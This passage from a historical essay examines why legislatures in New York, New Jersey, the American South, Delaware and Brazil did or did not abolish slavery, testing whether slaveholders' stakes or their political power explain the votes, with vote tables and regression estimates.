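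Gigantino's figures make it hard to believe that northern slaves had lost their value by 1799, as a defender of the stake version might argue. People were still acquiring slaves in the 1790s, when the number of slaves in New York City rose by 22% and the number of slaveholders by 33%. New Jersey had 9% more slaves in 1800 than in 1790. The law's terms, more than any collapse in the market, kept the owners' losses small.

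Slaveholders in Bergen County were not satisfied and petitioned for repeal in 1806, calling New Jersey's law unconstitutional and "unjustly severe". Gigantino thinks the law passed because Thomas Jefferson's party, whose state leaders included several abolitionists, made its members vote together, including those from counties with many slaves. That may explain some eastern votes. But many members of the rival Federalist party also supported the bill, and only five legislators opposed it, so party discipline can hardly have decided the result.

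### Why did New York finish the job when New Jersey did not?

The gradual laws left a generation in slavery for life. In New York, the Assembly passed bills in 1815 and 1816 to ease the terms of the gradual law, but the Senate blocked both. An earlier bill died in 1814 in a Senate committee whose three members, including the future president Martin Van Buren, all came from slaveholding families. In their report, they called the bill "too great an innovation on private rights".

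In January 1817 Governor Daniel Tompkins asked the legislature to end slavery by 4 July 1827. By that date, everyone born before the 1799 law took effect would be at least 28, the age at which the law freed men born under it. Tompkins told legislators that most of these slaves would by then be worth very little to their owners. The Assembly added the date to a pending bill by 62 votes to 23. The Senate, which had been the obstacle for three years, agreed by a large majority after amending the bill to relieve owners of the duty to support elderly people it freed. Emancipation on those terms could leave an owner of elderly slaves financially better off.

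Landy estimates that up to 4,680 people went free in 1827, without payment to their owners. One owner later challenged the law as a seizure of property, but John Savage, chief justice of the New York Supreme Court, upheld it.

New Jersey had no equivalent law for slaves born before 1804. An 1846 act renamed its remaining slaves "apprentices" but bound them for life. Gigantino describes a 67-year-old woman named Catherine, whose owner sold her for $20 in February 1856 with a bill of sale that called her a "slave for life". At that price, it is hard to argue that owners' potential losses kept her in bondage, and nobody with enough power cared to push for emancipation.

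### Could the Thirteenth Amendment have passed with the South voting?

A constitutional amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of those voting in each house of Congress, and then of three-quarters of the states. The Senate approved the Thirteenth Amendment on 8 April 1864 by 38 to 6. Four of the six votes against came from Kentucky and Delaware, slave states that had stayed in the Union. In June the House voted 93 to 65 in favour, 13 votes short of two-thirds. President Abraham Lincoln won re-election that November on a platform that called for the amendment, and pressed the same House to vote again. On 31 January 1865 the House passed the amendment by 119 to 56, two votes more than required.

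James Rollins of Missouri was one of the members who switched. He owned slaves when he voted no in June. By the second vote, in January, he no longer owned any, because a Missouri convention had abolished slavery in the state earlier that month.

Eleven states had no members in the House: Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia, Florida, Alabama, Mississippi, Louisiana, Arkansas, Tennessee and Texas. They had left the Union in 1860 and 1861 and were at war with it. Together they were entitled to 58 House seats and 22 Senate seats, and nearly all of the Senate seats were also empty.

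| Vote | Actual result | With the seceded states all voting no | Votes in favour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, April 1864 | 38–6 | 38–28 | 44 |
| House, January 1865 | 119–56 | 119–114 | 156 |

The amendment would have won a bare majority in both houses but fallen short of the two-thirds it needed in each. Even this understates the obstacle, because the war had changed the minds of many northerners who voted for it. Early in 1861, after seven states had seceded, two-thirds of each house approved a different amendment, which would have stopped Congress from ever interfering with slavery in the states. Most of those who voted for it represented places where slavery was illegal and had no slaves to lose, but they were willing to guarantee slavery forever if that would keep the Union together. The war began before enough states could ratify that amendment.

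Ratification was a harder barrier than Congress. In 1860, slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 states, and any nine states could have blocked an amendment. Ratifying one without any of those fifteen would have required 45 free states. Even today, with 50 states in the country, the same fifteen could block an amendment.

The federal government counted 36 states in 1865, including the eleven that had seceded, so the Thirteenth Amendment needed 27 ratifications. Georgia provided the 27th on 6 December. Eight of the 27 states had belonged to the Confederacy, and their legislatures had little freedom to refuse. Some belonged to governments that Unionists had set up during the war under the protection of federal troops. The others met after the surrender, when President Andrew Johnson was pressing them to ratify as a condition of rejoining the Union. That same December, Congress refused to seat members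 from these eight states, even though their ratifications had counted toward the 27.

Some Republicans argued for leaving the seceded states out of the ratification count. That would have left 25 states, of which 19 had to ratify, and New Hampshire became the 19th on 1 July 1865. The amendment also passed with the defeated states included, but that count relied on their consent under occupation.

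In 1860, southern slaveholders were a small minority of the nation but had a secure veto over abolition by amendment. They lost that veto by leaving Congress and then losing the war. The Thirteenth Amendment is therefore poor evidence that an outside majority will free slaves by an ordinary vote, and much weaker evidence than Britain's 1833 Act.

New Jersey's legislature rejected the Thirteenth Amendment in March 1865. The legislatures of Delaware and Kentucky, where slavery was still legal, also rejected it. Payer's *Understanding New Jersey's Gradual Abolition Act* dates the end of slavery in New Jersey to 23 January 1866, when the state ratified the amendment, though it had already been binding there for several weeks. The 1860 census had found 18 slaves in the state. Almost no New Jersey voters had money at stake in slavery, but Democrats controlled the legislature in 1865, and most of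 them opposed the amendment.

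## Why did the South keep slavery when most white families owned no slaves?

No southern state abolished slavery before the Civil War, although slaveholding families were a minority in all fifteen. *The U.S. Secession Crisis as a Breakdown of Democracy* (Grodzins and Moss, 2023) reports that nearly all white men in the region could vote by the 1840s, except in Virginia and North Carolina, which dropped their property requirements in the 1850s. In the presidential election of 1860, 74% of eligible southern men voted. Non-owners had enough votes to outvote owners, but they did not use them to end slavery.

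### Who sat in the southern legislatures?

Slaveholders were far more common in the Southern legislatures than among the people who elected them. A Macmillan history textbook, adapting counts by the historian Ralph Wooster, gives the shares of legislators in 1860 who owned slaves and who were planters, meaning that they owned at least twenty. The figures for families come from *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States*.

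| State, 1860 | Slaveholder share of families | Slaveholder share of legislators | Planters' share of legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 49% | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| South Carolina | 46% | 81.7% | 55.4% |
| Georgia | 37% | 71.6% | 29.0% |
| Alabama | 35% | 76.3% | 40.8% |
| Florida | 34% | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Louisiana | 29% | 63.8% | 23.5% |
| Texas | 28% | 54.1% | 18.1% |
| North Carolina | 28% | 85.8% | 36.6% |
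| Virginia | 26% | 67.3% | 24.2% |
| Tennessee | 25% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Kentucky | 23% | 60.6% | 8.4% |
| Arkansas | 20% | 42.0% | 13.0% |
| Missouri | 13% | 41.2% | 5.3% |
| Maryland | 12% | 53.4% | 19.3% |
| Delaware | 3% | no figure | no figure |

Slaveholders held most of the seats in twelve of the fourteen legislatures that Wooster counted. Even if every legislator without slaves had voted for abolition, it could have passed only in Arkansas and Missouri. The power version of the claim therefore fits most of the South well. But Arkansas and Missouri also kept slavery, so something other than a slaveholding majority in the legislature protected it there.

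Slave owners had an advantage partly because voters in both the North and the South elected rich men, and in the South the rich had their money in slaves. Bellani, Hager and Maurer compared legislators in Alabama, Florida, Virginia and Kentucky with those in New York and Wisconsin between 1850 and 1880. They counted members of slaveholding families in the South and men in the richest quarter of landowners in the North. Each group typically held 60% to 80% of the seats. The two groups were of roughly similar size, since slaveholders were 23% to 35% of families in the four southern states.

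Slaveholding politicians still had to win elections, so they could not simply ignore the non-owners whose votes they needed. Walter Steele, who ran for the North Carolina legislature in 1846, hated campaigning but learned to speak with a "candied tongue", a phrase Macmillan quotes. The secession crisis of 1860–61 provides some evidence that such politicians did listen to non-owners.

### How much did apportionment matter?

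After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860, six states of the Lower South held conventions to decide whether to leave the Union. Voters elected the delegates, whose decision was final without a referendum. In *The Institutional Determinants of Southern Secession*, Chacón and Jensen (2017) estimate that a district where 21% of the people were slaves had 65% of its state's average number of delegates per adult white man, while a district where 65% were slaves had more than twice the average.

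Across the six states, the tilt toward districts with many slaves was milder. A bare majority of delegates came from the districts where slaves made up the largest share of the population, and those districts contained 41% of the states' adult white men. In *Institutional Design and The U.S. Civil War*, Jensen (2015) reports a larger imbalance for a different group, the counties where most voters supported secession. They had less than a third of the voters but elected half the delegates.

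Geography also helped slaveholders. Half of the non-owners lived in districts where they outnumbered owners by about five to one, but those districts chose only a third of the delegates. The other half lived in districts where they outnumbered owners by 1.4 to one, and those districts chose the remaining two-thirds. Opponents of secession got no more seats for winning a mountain county by a huge margin than for winning it narrowly.

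The secession conventions copied the apportionment of the state legislatures, which was much older than the crisis. Chacón and Jensen found that the districts with too many seats in 1860 were largely the same ones as in 1830. In the original states, the pattern went back to the first constitutions. Slaveholders had defended their extra seats for decades, though nobody had rigged the districts for secession.

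Judging by the votes cast, the tilt may have changed the result only in Georgia, where candidates for immediate secession got about 49%. They got 52% in Louisiana, 56% in Alabama and 57% in Mississippi. Chacón and Jensen think these figures overstate support for secession, because turnout was about a quarter lower than in the presidential election a few weeks before and fell most in the districts that secessionists won. They suggest that many people who stayed at home opposed secession, but the evidence for that is mostly letters and recollections. In the published version, *The Political and Economic Geography of Southern Secession* (2020), they conclude only that the bias may have decided the result in Alabama and Georgia.

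They also estimate in their 2017 paper that less than 10% of the electorate was enough to elect a majority of delegates in four of the six states. This figure is less extreme than it sounds, because even with perfectly equal districts and full turnout, just over a quarter of voters can elect a majority by narrowly winning just over half the seats.

The more important limit is that these votes were on secession, not abolition. The "cooperationists" who opposed immediate secession included both convinced Unionists and defenders of slavery who wanted the southern states to bargain as a bloc. A slaveholder could also vote against secession because secession looked like the quickest way to lose his slaves.

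Chacón and Jensen collected 27 roll-call votes from seven secession conventions, including those of Arkansas and Virginia, and compared them with the slave share of each delegate's district. In Georgia, a delegate from a district in the bottom quarter by slave share had a predicted 29% chance of taking the secessionist side, against 85% for one from the top quarter. The pattern held after they allowed for the number of slaves the delegate owned. Non-owners in the hill counties could evidently get their representatives to vote against the planters on secession, the largest question of the day. Those representatives had not been voting against slavery, which suggests that most non-owners had not asked them to.

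### What tied non-owners to slavery?

Some white farmers who could not afford to buy a slave hired one instead, for a year or for the harvest. But only a small share of slaves were hired out at any time, and some of the people hiring them were slaveholders who needed more workers.

Others were creditors. Slaves made good security for a loan because a lender could seize them and sell them in a distant market, which was impossible with land. A shopkeeper who had sold goods on credit to a planter might never be repaid if the planter's slaves went free. Abolition would also have left Georgia's other taxpayers to make up the lost revenue from taxes on slaves. Macmillan reports that these taxes brought in about half of the state's revenue in 1850, even though the rate was very low.

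Many families without slaves also had a stake in slavery because close relatives owned slaves. Suppose that 26% of families owned slaves and that each family had four closely related families, such as those of parents, siblings or married children. If ownership were random, the chance that at least one of the four owned slaves would be 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70%. Ownership ran in families, so the true figure was lower, but it must have been well above 26%. Ownership also rose steeply with age, so young men had reason to expect to own slaves later.

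Nobody seems to have separated the effects of these ties in voting data, so it is hard to say how much any of them influenced elections. All of them should have been weakest where there were the fewest slaves, which makes western Virginia and Delaware especially informative. Non-owners in western Virginia tried to end slavery, while Delaware's legislature kept it even though hardly anyone there owned slaves.

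### How close did Virginia come in 1832?

In August 1831 Nat Turner, a slave and preacher in Southampton County, Virginia, led a revolt that killed 57 white people, according to Kuypers, *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia*. That winter the legislature received petitions for gradual emancipation and for removing free black people, and the House of Delegates sent them to a committee made up mostly of easterners. All but two of the 21 members owned slaves, according to *Partus Sequitur Ventrem*, a chapter of the thesis *Can These Be The Sons of Their Fathers* (1997).

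On 11 January 1832 William Goode, a defender of slavery, moved to stop the committee from considering emancipation, because he thought that discussing it would encourage revolts and lower the price of slaves. Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a grandson of the former president, responded by proposing to put a plan to the voters. Under the plan, children born to enslaved mothers from 4 July 1840 would become the property of the state, males at 21 and females at 18. The state would then hire them out until they had earned the cost of their removal from the United States.

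Randolph's plan would have cost slaveholders very little. It would not have freed anyone then alive, and owners could have avoided almost any loss by selling children born later out of Virginia before they came of age. Those children would have remained slaves in Mississippi or Alabama. Opponents still objected that the plan offered owners no compensation for the children, whom they regarded as property even before birth.

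The House debated for two weeks, with the public watching. Kuypers found that both sides called slavery an evil but disagreed about whether Virginia could afford to end it. Western delegates said they were acting in self-defence, since other states were closing their markets to Virginia's slaves and the growing slave population might spread over the mountains. Easterners argued that emancipation would confiscate their constituents' property and ruin the state.

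The decisive vote came on 25 January 1832, on a resolution by William Ballard Preston of Montgomery County, in the west, that it was expedient to pass some law for the abolition of slavery. The House rejected it by 73 to 58, according to the journal in the Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832*. Matching the names in the journal to counties gives the following split between the two sides of the Blue Ridge mountains.

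| Preston's amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| West of the Blue Ridge | about 49 | about 6 |
| East of the Blue Ridge | about 9 | about 67 |

The House then voted by 67 to 60 for a preamble that lamented the "great evils" of the black population's condition and looked to a later time for action. It passed the amended report by 65 to 58, but nothing came of it.

Apportionment contributed to the defeat but probably did not decide it. The west had 56 of the 134 seats, or 42%, and a little under half of the white population. Apportioning seats by white population would have given the west about six more, but Preston needed eight members to change sides. The property requirement for voting, which Virginia kept until 1850, also excluded poorer men, and how they would have voted is unknown.

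The region a delegate represented best predicts his vote, which did not simply set owners against non-owners. Kuypers points out that many slaveholders supported emancipation, and The Washington Times (2008) describes Preston as the owner of several plantations and about 50 slaves. The stake version would predict this regional split if stakes are measured for a whole district. In the east, slaves were a large part of the population and of the wealth, so abolition threatened land values, credit and tax revenue as well as the owners.

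New York's legislature passed a similar gradual emancipation law in 1799, probably with slaveholders in most of the Senate seats, but slaves were by then less than 4% of the state's people, compared with almost 40% in Virginia. Nearly all Virginians who supported emancipation also wanted to remove the freed people, which would have been enormously expensive and which New York's law did not require.

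A few days after the debate, eastern members voted down a bill to lend money for improvements. Governor John Floyd, in his diary for February 1832, blamed the vote partly on revenge for the discussion of abolition. Western delegates had learned that raising the subject could lose them eastern votes for the roads and canals they wanted.

After that, open opposition to slavery became dangerous in most of the South. Critics lost college posts and pulpits, and mobs attacked some. Grodzins and Moss describe this as an erosion of democracy among white southerners, who could vote freely on many questions but could not safely campaign against slavery. By the 1850s, according to Gilliam (2000), Virginia's abolition movement was almost invisible, even in the west. The silence of southern non-owners is therefore hard to interpret. Many doubtless supported slavery, but those who did not had no antislavery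 party to vote for.

### Why did Delaware refuse to be paid?

Delaware had 1,798 slaves in 1860, and about nine in ten of its black residents were already free. Muchnick (2019), in *The Proving Ground*, explains why. Farmers had switched from tobacco, which needed attention almost every day from spring to autumn, to wheat and corn, which did not. Quakers and Methodists urged owners to free their slaves, and from 1787 the state severely restricted selling them out of state, so an owner with too many workers could not easily profit by sending them south. The share of Delaware's black people who were slaves fell from 70% in 1790 to 26% in 1810.

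In Delaware, owners freed their slaves one by one, but the legislature never passed an emancipation law. In the 1820s, 53 citizens petitioned for gradual emancipation, asking what excuse there could be for delay.

In November 1861 Lincoln tried to make Delaware the first slave state to accept compensated emancipation. *The Abolition of Slavery in Delaware* (Civil War Notebook, 2011) transcribes a newspaper report of the bill's terms. Slaves aged 35 or over would go free within 90 days, younger ones would go free on reaching 35, and slavery would end altogether on 1 January 1872. The federal government would pay about $500 for each slave, or about $900,000 in all. Lincoln later calculated that buying every slave in Delaware at $400 each would cost less than half a day of the war.

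Delaware's slaveholders would have received the money and kept many of their workers for years, at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere. Voters from the other white families, about 97% of the total, would have paid almost nothing. On the stake version, this should have been about the easiest abolition in American history. But the bill's supporters found they were one vote short in the state's House of Representatives and withdrew it.

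The historian George Fredrickson, in a passage posted by Delaware Liberal (2008), attributes the failure to a fear that freed black people would claim equal rights. *Abraham Lincoln and Delaware*, from Abraham Lincoln's Classroom, supports this by quoting a historian who judged that the status of black people had more to do with the state's 1860 election result than any other single factor. White Delawareans already lived among nearly 20,000 free black people, who could not vote. Freeing 1,800 more would hardly have changed the labour market, but it would have removed the last legal basis for treating black people as a class that could be owned.

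White Southerners who owned no slaves could still have a stake in slavery, because abolition threatened their racial status. Lincoln could offer to pay slaveholders for their slaves, but he had nothing to offer a white farmer who owned none and only wanted to keep that status.

However, I would not attribute the whole result to race. Delaware's three counties each had the same number of legislators, although New Castle, the most northern and least attached to slavery, had about half the population. Kent and Sussex, where most of the slaves lived, therefore controlled two-thirds of the seats. The bill fell only one vote short, so it might well have passed under fairer apportionment. Party also mattered, since Democrats were reluctant to give Lincoln a victory.

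Delaware's legislature also rejected the Thirteenth Amendment in February 1865, when the Confederacy was near defeat and slavery had little future anywhere. The Tenth Amendment Center, a states' rights advocacy group, notes that some of the state's leading politicians had remained hostile to Lincoln's government throughout the war. Slavery in Delaware ended only that December, when enough other states had ratified the amendment. Delaware did not ratify it until 1901.

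### Why did Maryland and Missouri act when Delaware did not?

Maryland had about 87,000 slaves in 1860 and Missouri about 115,000. A far larger share of families held slaves in both states than in Delaware, yet both abolished slavery before the Thirteenth Amendment did, as did West Virginia. The war had made this possible by changing who could take part in politics.

West Virginia was formed from the part of Virginia that refused to secede. It had few slaves, but the convention that wrote its first constitution in the winter of 1861–62 avoided the question of emancipation. Congress then made gradual emancipation a condition of statehood. Voters accepted the condition in March 1863 by about 28,000 to 600, with many Confederate sympathisers absent or unwilling to vote, and the legislature freed the remaining slaves in February 1865. Western Virginians had fought the planters over legislative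 seats and taxes for decades, but the demand to end slavery came from Congress, an outside body with no slaveholders' votes to lose.

In 1860, slaveholders held 53% of the seats in Maryland's legislature. By 1864, Unionists who wanted immediate emancipation controlled the state's politics. They called a convention, which wrote abolition without compensation into a new constitution and required voters to swear an oath of loyalty before voting on it. The constitution lost by about 2,000 votes among civilians voting at home, but passed by 30,174 to 29,799 overall because Maryland's Union soldiers favoured it by ten to one.

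In 1863 a Missouri convention voted to end slavery gradually from 1870. Radicals thought this much too slow, and in November 1864 voters who had sworn loyalty to the Union elected another convention. In January 1865 it abolished slavery immediately by 60 votes to 4, without paying the owners. A convention of sixteen Unionists, chaired by a slaveholder, also abolished slavery in 1864 in the corner of Virginia that Union troops held.

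The power version explains these cases fairly well, since secessionists had left, joined the Confederate army or lost the vote. But the stake version may also help explain them, because owners had less to lose by the time of the vote. By 1864 slaves in Maryland were walking away to Washington, where slavery had ended in 1862, or enlisting in the Union army, and few people would pay much for a slave who might soon be gone.

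Kentucky helps to separate the effect of falling slave prices from that of a change in who held power. Its slaves also left in great numbers to join the army, and the price of those who remained collapsed. But its politics changed much less, and conservative Unionists who wanted to keep slavery stayed in control. Like Delaware, Kentucky rejected the Thirteenth Amendment. Falling prices were evidently not enough without a change in who held power, at least in the time available.

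None of these votes shows what southern states would have done in peacetime. Federal troops were present in all of these states, and the war had partly shaped the electorates that approved abolition.

### Why secede from a Union that could not abolish slavery?

Lincoln won in 1860 without carrying a single slave state. Slaveholders could count on the Senate while slave and free states were equal in number, but California's admission in 1850 ended that. By 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. Lincoln's Republican Party promised to leave slavery alone in the states where it existed, but it meant to keep slavery out of the western territories. Lincoln had argued in 1858 that this would put slavery on a path to "ultimate extinction".

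The South still had enough states to block any abolition amendment, so the danger from the North was real but distant. Some slaveholders worried more about their neighbours who owned no slaves. Daniel Hamilton, the federal marshal in Charleston, doubted in February 1860 that 360,000 slaveholders could dictate terms to 3,000,000 non-slaveholders, and wrote that he feared the abolitionists less than "our own people". A Republican president would appoint postmasters and customs officers throughout the South. Those jobs could have given non-owners a reason to join an antislavery party, first in places like Missouri and Maryland, where slaveholders were already few.

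On this view, secession was an attempt to move the decision about slavery into a smaller polity that slaveholders could be sure of controlling. The order in which states left fits this. The share of families who held slaves was highest in the seven states that seceded before the war began, lower (25.3%) in the four that seceded after the fighting started, and lowest in the four slave states that stayed in the Union.

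Voters in the second group had more of a say. North Carolina and Tennessee held referendums on whether to call a convention, and voters in both states rejected the idea. Virginia's convention voted against secession on 4 April 1861. It reversed itself on 17 April, after Confederate forces had fired on Fort Sumter and Lincoln had called for troops, because Virginia now had to choose a side in a war.

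Grodzins and Moss argue that silencing critics also made secession look safer than it was, because southern leaders heard too little about the economic and military odds against them. But these leaders knew how much popular support they had. Alfred Aldrich, a South Carolina legislator who wanted to secede, warned that a referendum would be "an utter failure" and asked "whoever waited for the common people when a great move was to be made?" The state's governor, William Gist, did not trust the other slave states either. Two days after Lincoln's election, he asked the governor of Mississippi not to propose a joint southern council, because he expected the border states to outvote them.

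## How did Brazil's landowner-dominated parliament come to vote for abolition?

On 13 May 1888, a law of two short articles freed every slave in Brazil at once and paid the owners nothing. Brazil's own legislature passed the law, although it was chosen by a very small electorate and had protected slavery for decades. It did so without Brazil having been defeated by a foreign army or its planters overruled by a parliament overseas. That makes Brazil the hardest case for the claim, especially for the power version, in which slaveholders must not control the deciding body.

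### Who voted, and who owned slaves?

A law needed the approval of the elected Chamber of Deputies, the Senate and the emperor, Pedro II. The emperor appointed senators for life, chose the prime minister and could dissolve the Chamber. In January 1881 a reform made elections direct and limited new voters to men who could read, when only about one Brazilian in six could. It cut the electorate from around a tenth of the population to around 1%. Bethell, in *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*, describes the December 1884 contest in Recife, a large north-eastern port, where Joaquim Nabuco, the country's best-known abolitionist, spoke to crowds of hundreds and sometimes thousands, then won by 746 votes to 744.

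The reform shrank the electorate, but the smaller electorate was not necessarily more proslavery. Abolitionists expected to gain from the reform because it gave towns more weight and made fraud harder.

Nobody seems to have counted how many Brazilian voters or households owned slaves, so Brazil can't be compared directly with the American slave states, where 26% of families owned them. Slaves were about 15% of Brazil's population in 1872. Drescher (1995) argues in *A abolição brasileira em perspectiva comparativa* that slave ownership became less common among free people after 1850 because rising prices meant fewer of them could afford slaves. Very probably, only a minority of free households owned slaves. Ownership must have been more common among the few men who could vote, but nobody can say by how much.

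The deputies are just as hard to classify. Seyler and Silve (2022), in *The end of slavery in Brazil*, looked them up in a biographical dictionary, which lists about two-thirds under law and only 3% as landowners or businessmen. But a lawyer could come from a planter's family or owe his seat to a planter. Historians of the period generally hold that slaveholding landowners dominated the parliament. This is a judgement about patronage, and it is much weaker evidence than the counts of slaveholding legislators for the American South.

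### How did the planters' interests split?

Slave ships brought more than two million Africans to Brazil between 1800 and 1850. In 1850 British warships began to pursue slavers into Brazilian ports, and the Brazilian government shut down the trade within about a year. Deaths among Brazil's slaves outnumbered births, so their number fell from at least two million at mid-century to 1.5 million in 1872 and about one million in 1886.

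Coffee planters in the south-eastern provinces of Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and Minas Gerais still wanted more workers and bought slaves from the rest of Brazil. Dealers moved 5,000 to 6,000 slaves a year between provinces for two decades, and about 10,000 a year by the late 1870s. The north-east, an old sugar region, had held two-thirds of the country's slaves in 1822. By the end of the 1870s it had fewer slaves than Minas Gerais alone.

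Each sale gave a coffee planter another worker and left the seller's province with less reason to defend slavery. Some politicians foresaw this soon after 1850, when north-easterners tried to ban the trade between provinces. In 1854 one northern deputy warned that Brazil would divide as the United States had. According to Drescher, slaves made up more than a tenth of the population in 14 of 21 provinces in 1874, but in fewer than half by 1884. The coffee provinces acted only in December 1880 and January 1881, when their assemblies taxed incoming slaves so heavily that the trade almost stopped. By then they feared that regions without slaves would shelter fugitives and support abolition.

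The coffee planters were also divided. Those in the Paraíba valley, mostly in Rio province, had worn out much of their land and had bought slaves at high prices. Those on the São Paulo frontier had plenty of good land but could not find enough slaves to work it, so they had to look for other labour anyway. Bethell warns against treating these planters as opponents of slavery, since most preferred slaves until they had a replacement.

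Ceará, a poor north-eastern province, had sold many of its slaves south during a severe drought. In 1883 the raftsmen of its main port refused to ferry any more of them out to the steamers, and on 25 March 1884 Ceará became the first province to free all its slaves, who numbered only about 20,000. Amazonas, which had 1,600, and Rio Grande do Sul, which had 60,000, followed later that year.

### How did the first emancipation law pass?

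Parliament rejected a bill for gradual emancipation in 1852 and then left the subject alone for more than fifteen years. Emperor Pedro II revived it in January 1864, during the American Civil War, when he told his new prime minister that Brazil had to think about the future of slavery and suggested freeing slaves' children. British warships had forced Brazil to act against the slave trade, and he did not want that to happen again.

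Pedro II then spent seven years looking for a government that would act. One cabinet shelved the bills he had commissioned, and a war with Paraguay gave ministers a reason to wait. In 1868, impatient with the progress of the war, he appointed a prime minister who totally opposed abolition. In March 1871 he found a Conservative, the Viscount of Rio Branco, who was willing to take a bill to parliament.

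The 1871 law made every child born to an enslaved mother free. The mother's owner kept the child until the age of eight, and could then hand the child over to the state in exchange for government bonds or keep the child's labour until the age of 21. Most owners chose the labour. Like New York's law of 1799, the law freed nobody who was already a slave.

The law also ordered a national register of existing slaves, which in effect confirmed the owners' title to them. That title had been open to challenge because Brazil had banned slave imports in 1831, so the hundreds of thousands of Africans who landed after that were legally free, and so were their descendants. The owners gave up the labour that unborn children would have done as adults, and in return they got secure ownership of their existing slaves for life.

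The Chamber passed the bill by 61 votes to 35. Most of the opposition came from the coffee provinces, although São Paulo's deputies split evenly. Deputies from Pernambuco and Bahia helped pass it while slaves were still 12% to 20% of the people there. Drescher contrasts them with Delaware's legislators, who ten years earlier had refused full payment for freeing fewer than 2,000 slaves.

### What happened between 1884 and 1888?

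| Date | Proposal | Vote in the Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | Free the children of slaves | passed, 61–35 |
| 1880 | Debate abolition by 1890, with compensation | 18 of 122 deputies in favour |
| 1884 | Free slaves aged 60 and over, without compensation | defeated, 59–52 |
| 1885 | The same bill, after an election | defeated, 52–50 |
| 1885 | Free slaves aged 60 and over, most after further service | passed, 73–17 |
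| 1888 | Free all slaves immediately, without compensation | passed, with nine against |

In June 1884 the emperor asked Manuel de Sousa Dantas, a Liberal senator, to form a government. Dantas proposed to free slaves at 60 and pay their owners nothing. His bill covered about 110,000 people, a tenth of all slaves, and was the first serious attempt to take existing slaves from their owners. Few people of 60 could do much fieldwork, but some of those covered were younger and still worth a good deal. Many owners had exaggerated their slaves' ages when registering them, to make it look as if they had been imported before the ban of 1831.

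The Liberals had 75 deputies, 28 more than the Conservatives, but enough of them deserted Dantas to defeat him. Emperor Pedro II dissolved the Chamber, although his advisers on the Council of State opposed this by nine to three. After the election, the new Chamber also defeated Dantas, and this time the emperor refused to dissolve it.

The next prime minister, José Antônio Saraiva, rewrote the bill to calm the owners. Most slaves who reached 60 would have to work for up to three more years as compensation, and only those over 65 would go free unconditionally. The Chamber of Deputies passed it easily. The 17 votes against came from both sides, since some Liberals thought the bill too weak. The Conservative leader, the Baron of Cotegipe, then became prime minister to get it through the Senate. His party won the election of January 1886 in a landslide that removed almost every abolitionist deputy.

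In May 1888 the Chamber elected in that landslide voted for immediate abolition by more than nine to one. Eight of the nine deputies who voted against it came from the province of Rio de Janeiro.

### Did deputies vote according to their districts' stakes?

Seyler and Silve collected all thirteen roll-call votes on emancipation between 1884 and 1888 and matched each deputy to one of 122 districts. Deputies were absent about a fifth of the time, which left 1,284 recorded votes, 56% of them for the abolitionist side. The basic equation is:

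vote = province constant + roll-call constant + β × S + controls + error

The vote is 1 if the deputy took the abolitionist side and 0 otherwise, and S is the slave share of the district's population in 1872. The constants, called fixed effects, account for whatever made one province or roll call different from another, so β comes from comparing districts within the same province. The controls include party, crops, literacy and distance from the coast.

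The plain version of this regression in *Frontier planters, immigrants, and the abolition of slavery in Brazil* (Seyler and Silve, 2021) gives a β of −0.98. The standard deviation of S, a measure of how much districts typically differed, was 9.1 percentage points. A deputy whose district had one standard deviation more slavery was therefore about 9 percentage points more likely to vote against emancipation.

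That estimate could be wrong if, for example, local antislavery feeling had both reduced the number of slaves and influenced the deputy. One way around this problem is to use an instrument, something that affects the votes only by changing the slave share. The instrument here combines a district's distance from the roads that served the eighteenth-century gold mines with the extent of Portuguese enslavement of Indigenous people there in the sixteenth century. Seyler and Silve added a second instrument, built from statistical patterns in the data. With both, the effect of one standard deviation rises to 27 points.

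The paper's headline estimate of 27 points is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 9 points to about 45. The comparable estimate in the 2022 revision is only about 16 points, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the 8 points given by a plain regression, which Seyler and Silve now prefer. Every version has the same sign, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Party made a bigger difference. Liberals were 47 points more likely than other deputies to take the abolitionist side, although districts with fewer slaves were also more likely to elect Liberals.

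Seyler and Silve then looked at immigrants, who could replace slaves on the plantations. An increase of one standard deviation (4 percentage points) in a district's share of foreigners in 1890 raised the chance of an abolitionist vote by about 14 points, and by 23 in the south-east. But São Paulo received 6,500 immigrants in 1885, 32,000 in 1887 and 90,000 in 1888, so most of them arrived after the votes on the Dantas and Saraiva bills. Drescher also points out that planters recruited immigrants because they expected abolition. An instrument based on where earlier immigrants had settled gives nearly the same estimate, which supports the result, but a deputy in 1884 can only have been responding to immigrants his constituents hoped to get.

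A planter who had other workers could even gain from abolition if it hurt his competitors more. Seyler and Silve illustrate this with a textbook model of two producers. If they sell amounts q₁ and q₂ at a price of a − q₁ − q₂, and their costs per unit are c₁ and c₂, the first producer's profit is (a − 2c₁ + c₂)²/9. If abolition raises his unit cost by 1 and his rival's by 3, the term in brackets goes up by 1, so his profit rises. Brazil had thousands of coffee planters, but it grew so much of the world's coffee that higher costs in Rio could have raised the price that São Paulo planters received.

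Escape routes also mattered, though less. Fugitives had founded settlements called quilombos, often in rough or remote country, and planters near them had to spend more on guarding their slaves. In a district where half the people were slaves, an extra 20 square kilometres of quilombo land per municipality was associated with a 6-percentage-point higher chance of an abolitionist vote. But hardly any district had that many slaves, and at the average share of 15%, the same coefficients imply almost no effect. Quilombo land is also measured indirectly, using the communities that the Brazilian government recognises today.

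The study also has two general limits. Its slave shares date from 1872, and the internal slave trade kept moving people for years afterwards, so some districts had much less to lose in the 1880s than the data suggest. Each district also has the same slave share at every vote, so the study can explain why some deputies held out longer than others, but not why the whole Chamber moved so far in three years.

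The results give some support to the stake version, since deputies resisted abolition most where their constituents had most to lose. In *Investigating the Political Economy of Slavery Abolition in Brazil*, Seyler and Silve concede that the effect of slave numbers may just reflect owners protecting an investment. The study does not test the number version, because it measures slaves as a share of each district's population rather than slaveholders as a share of its voters.

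### Was parliament only ratifying a collapse?

Defenders of the power version usually reply that slavery was already finished by May 1888, so the planters' parliament had nothing left to give up.

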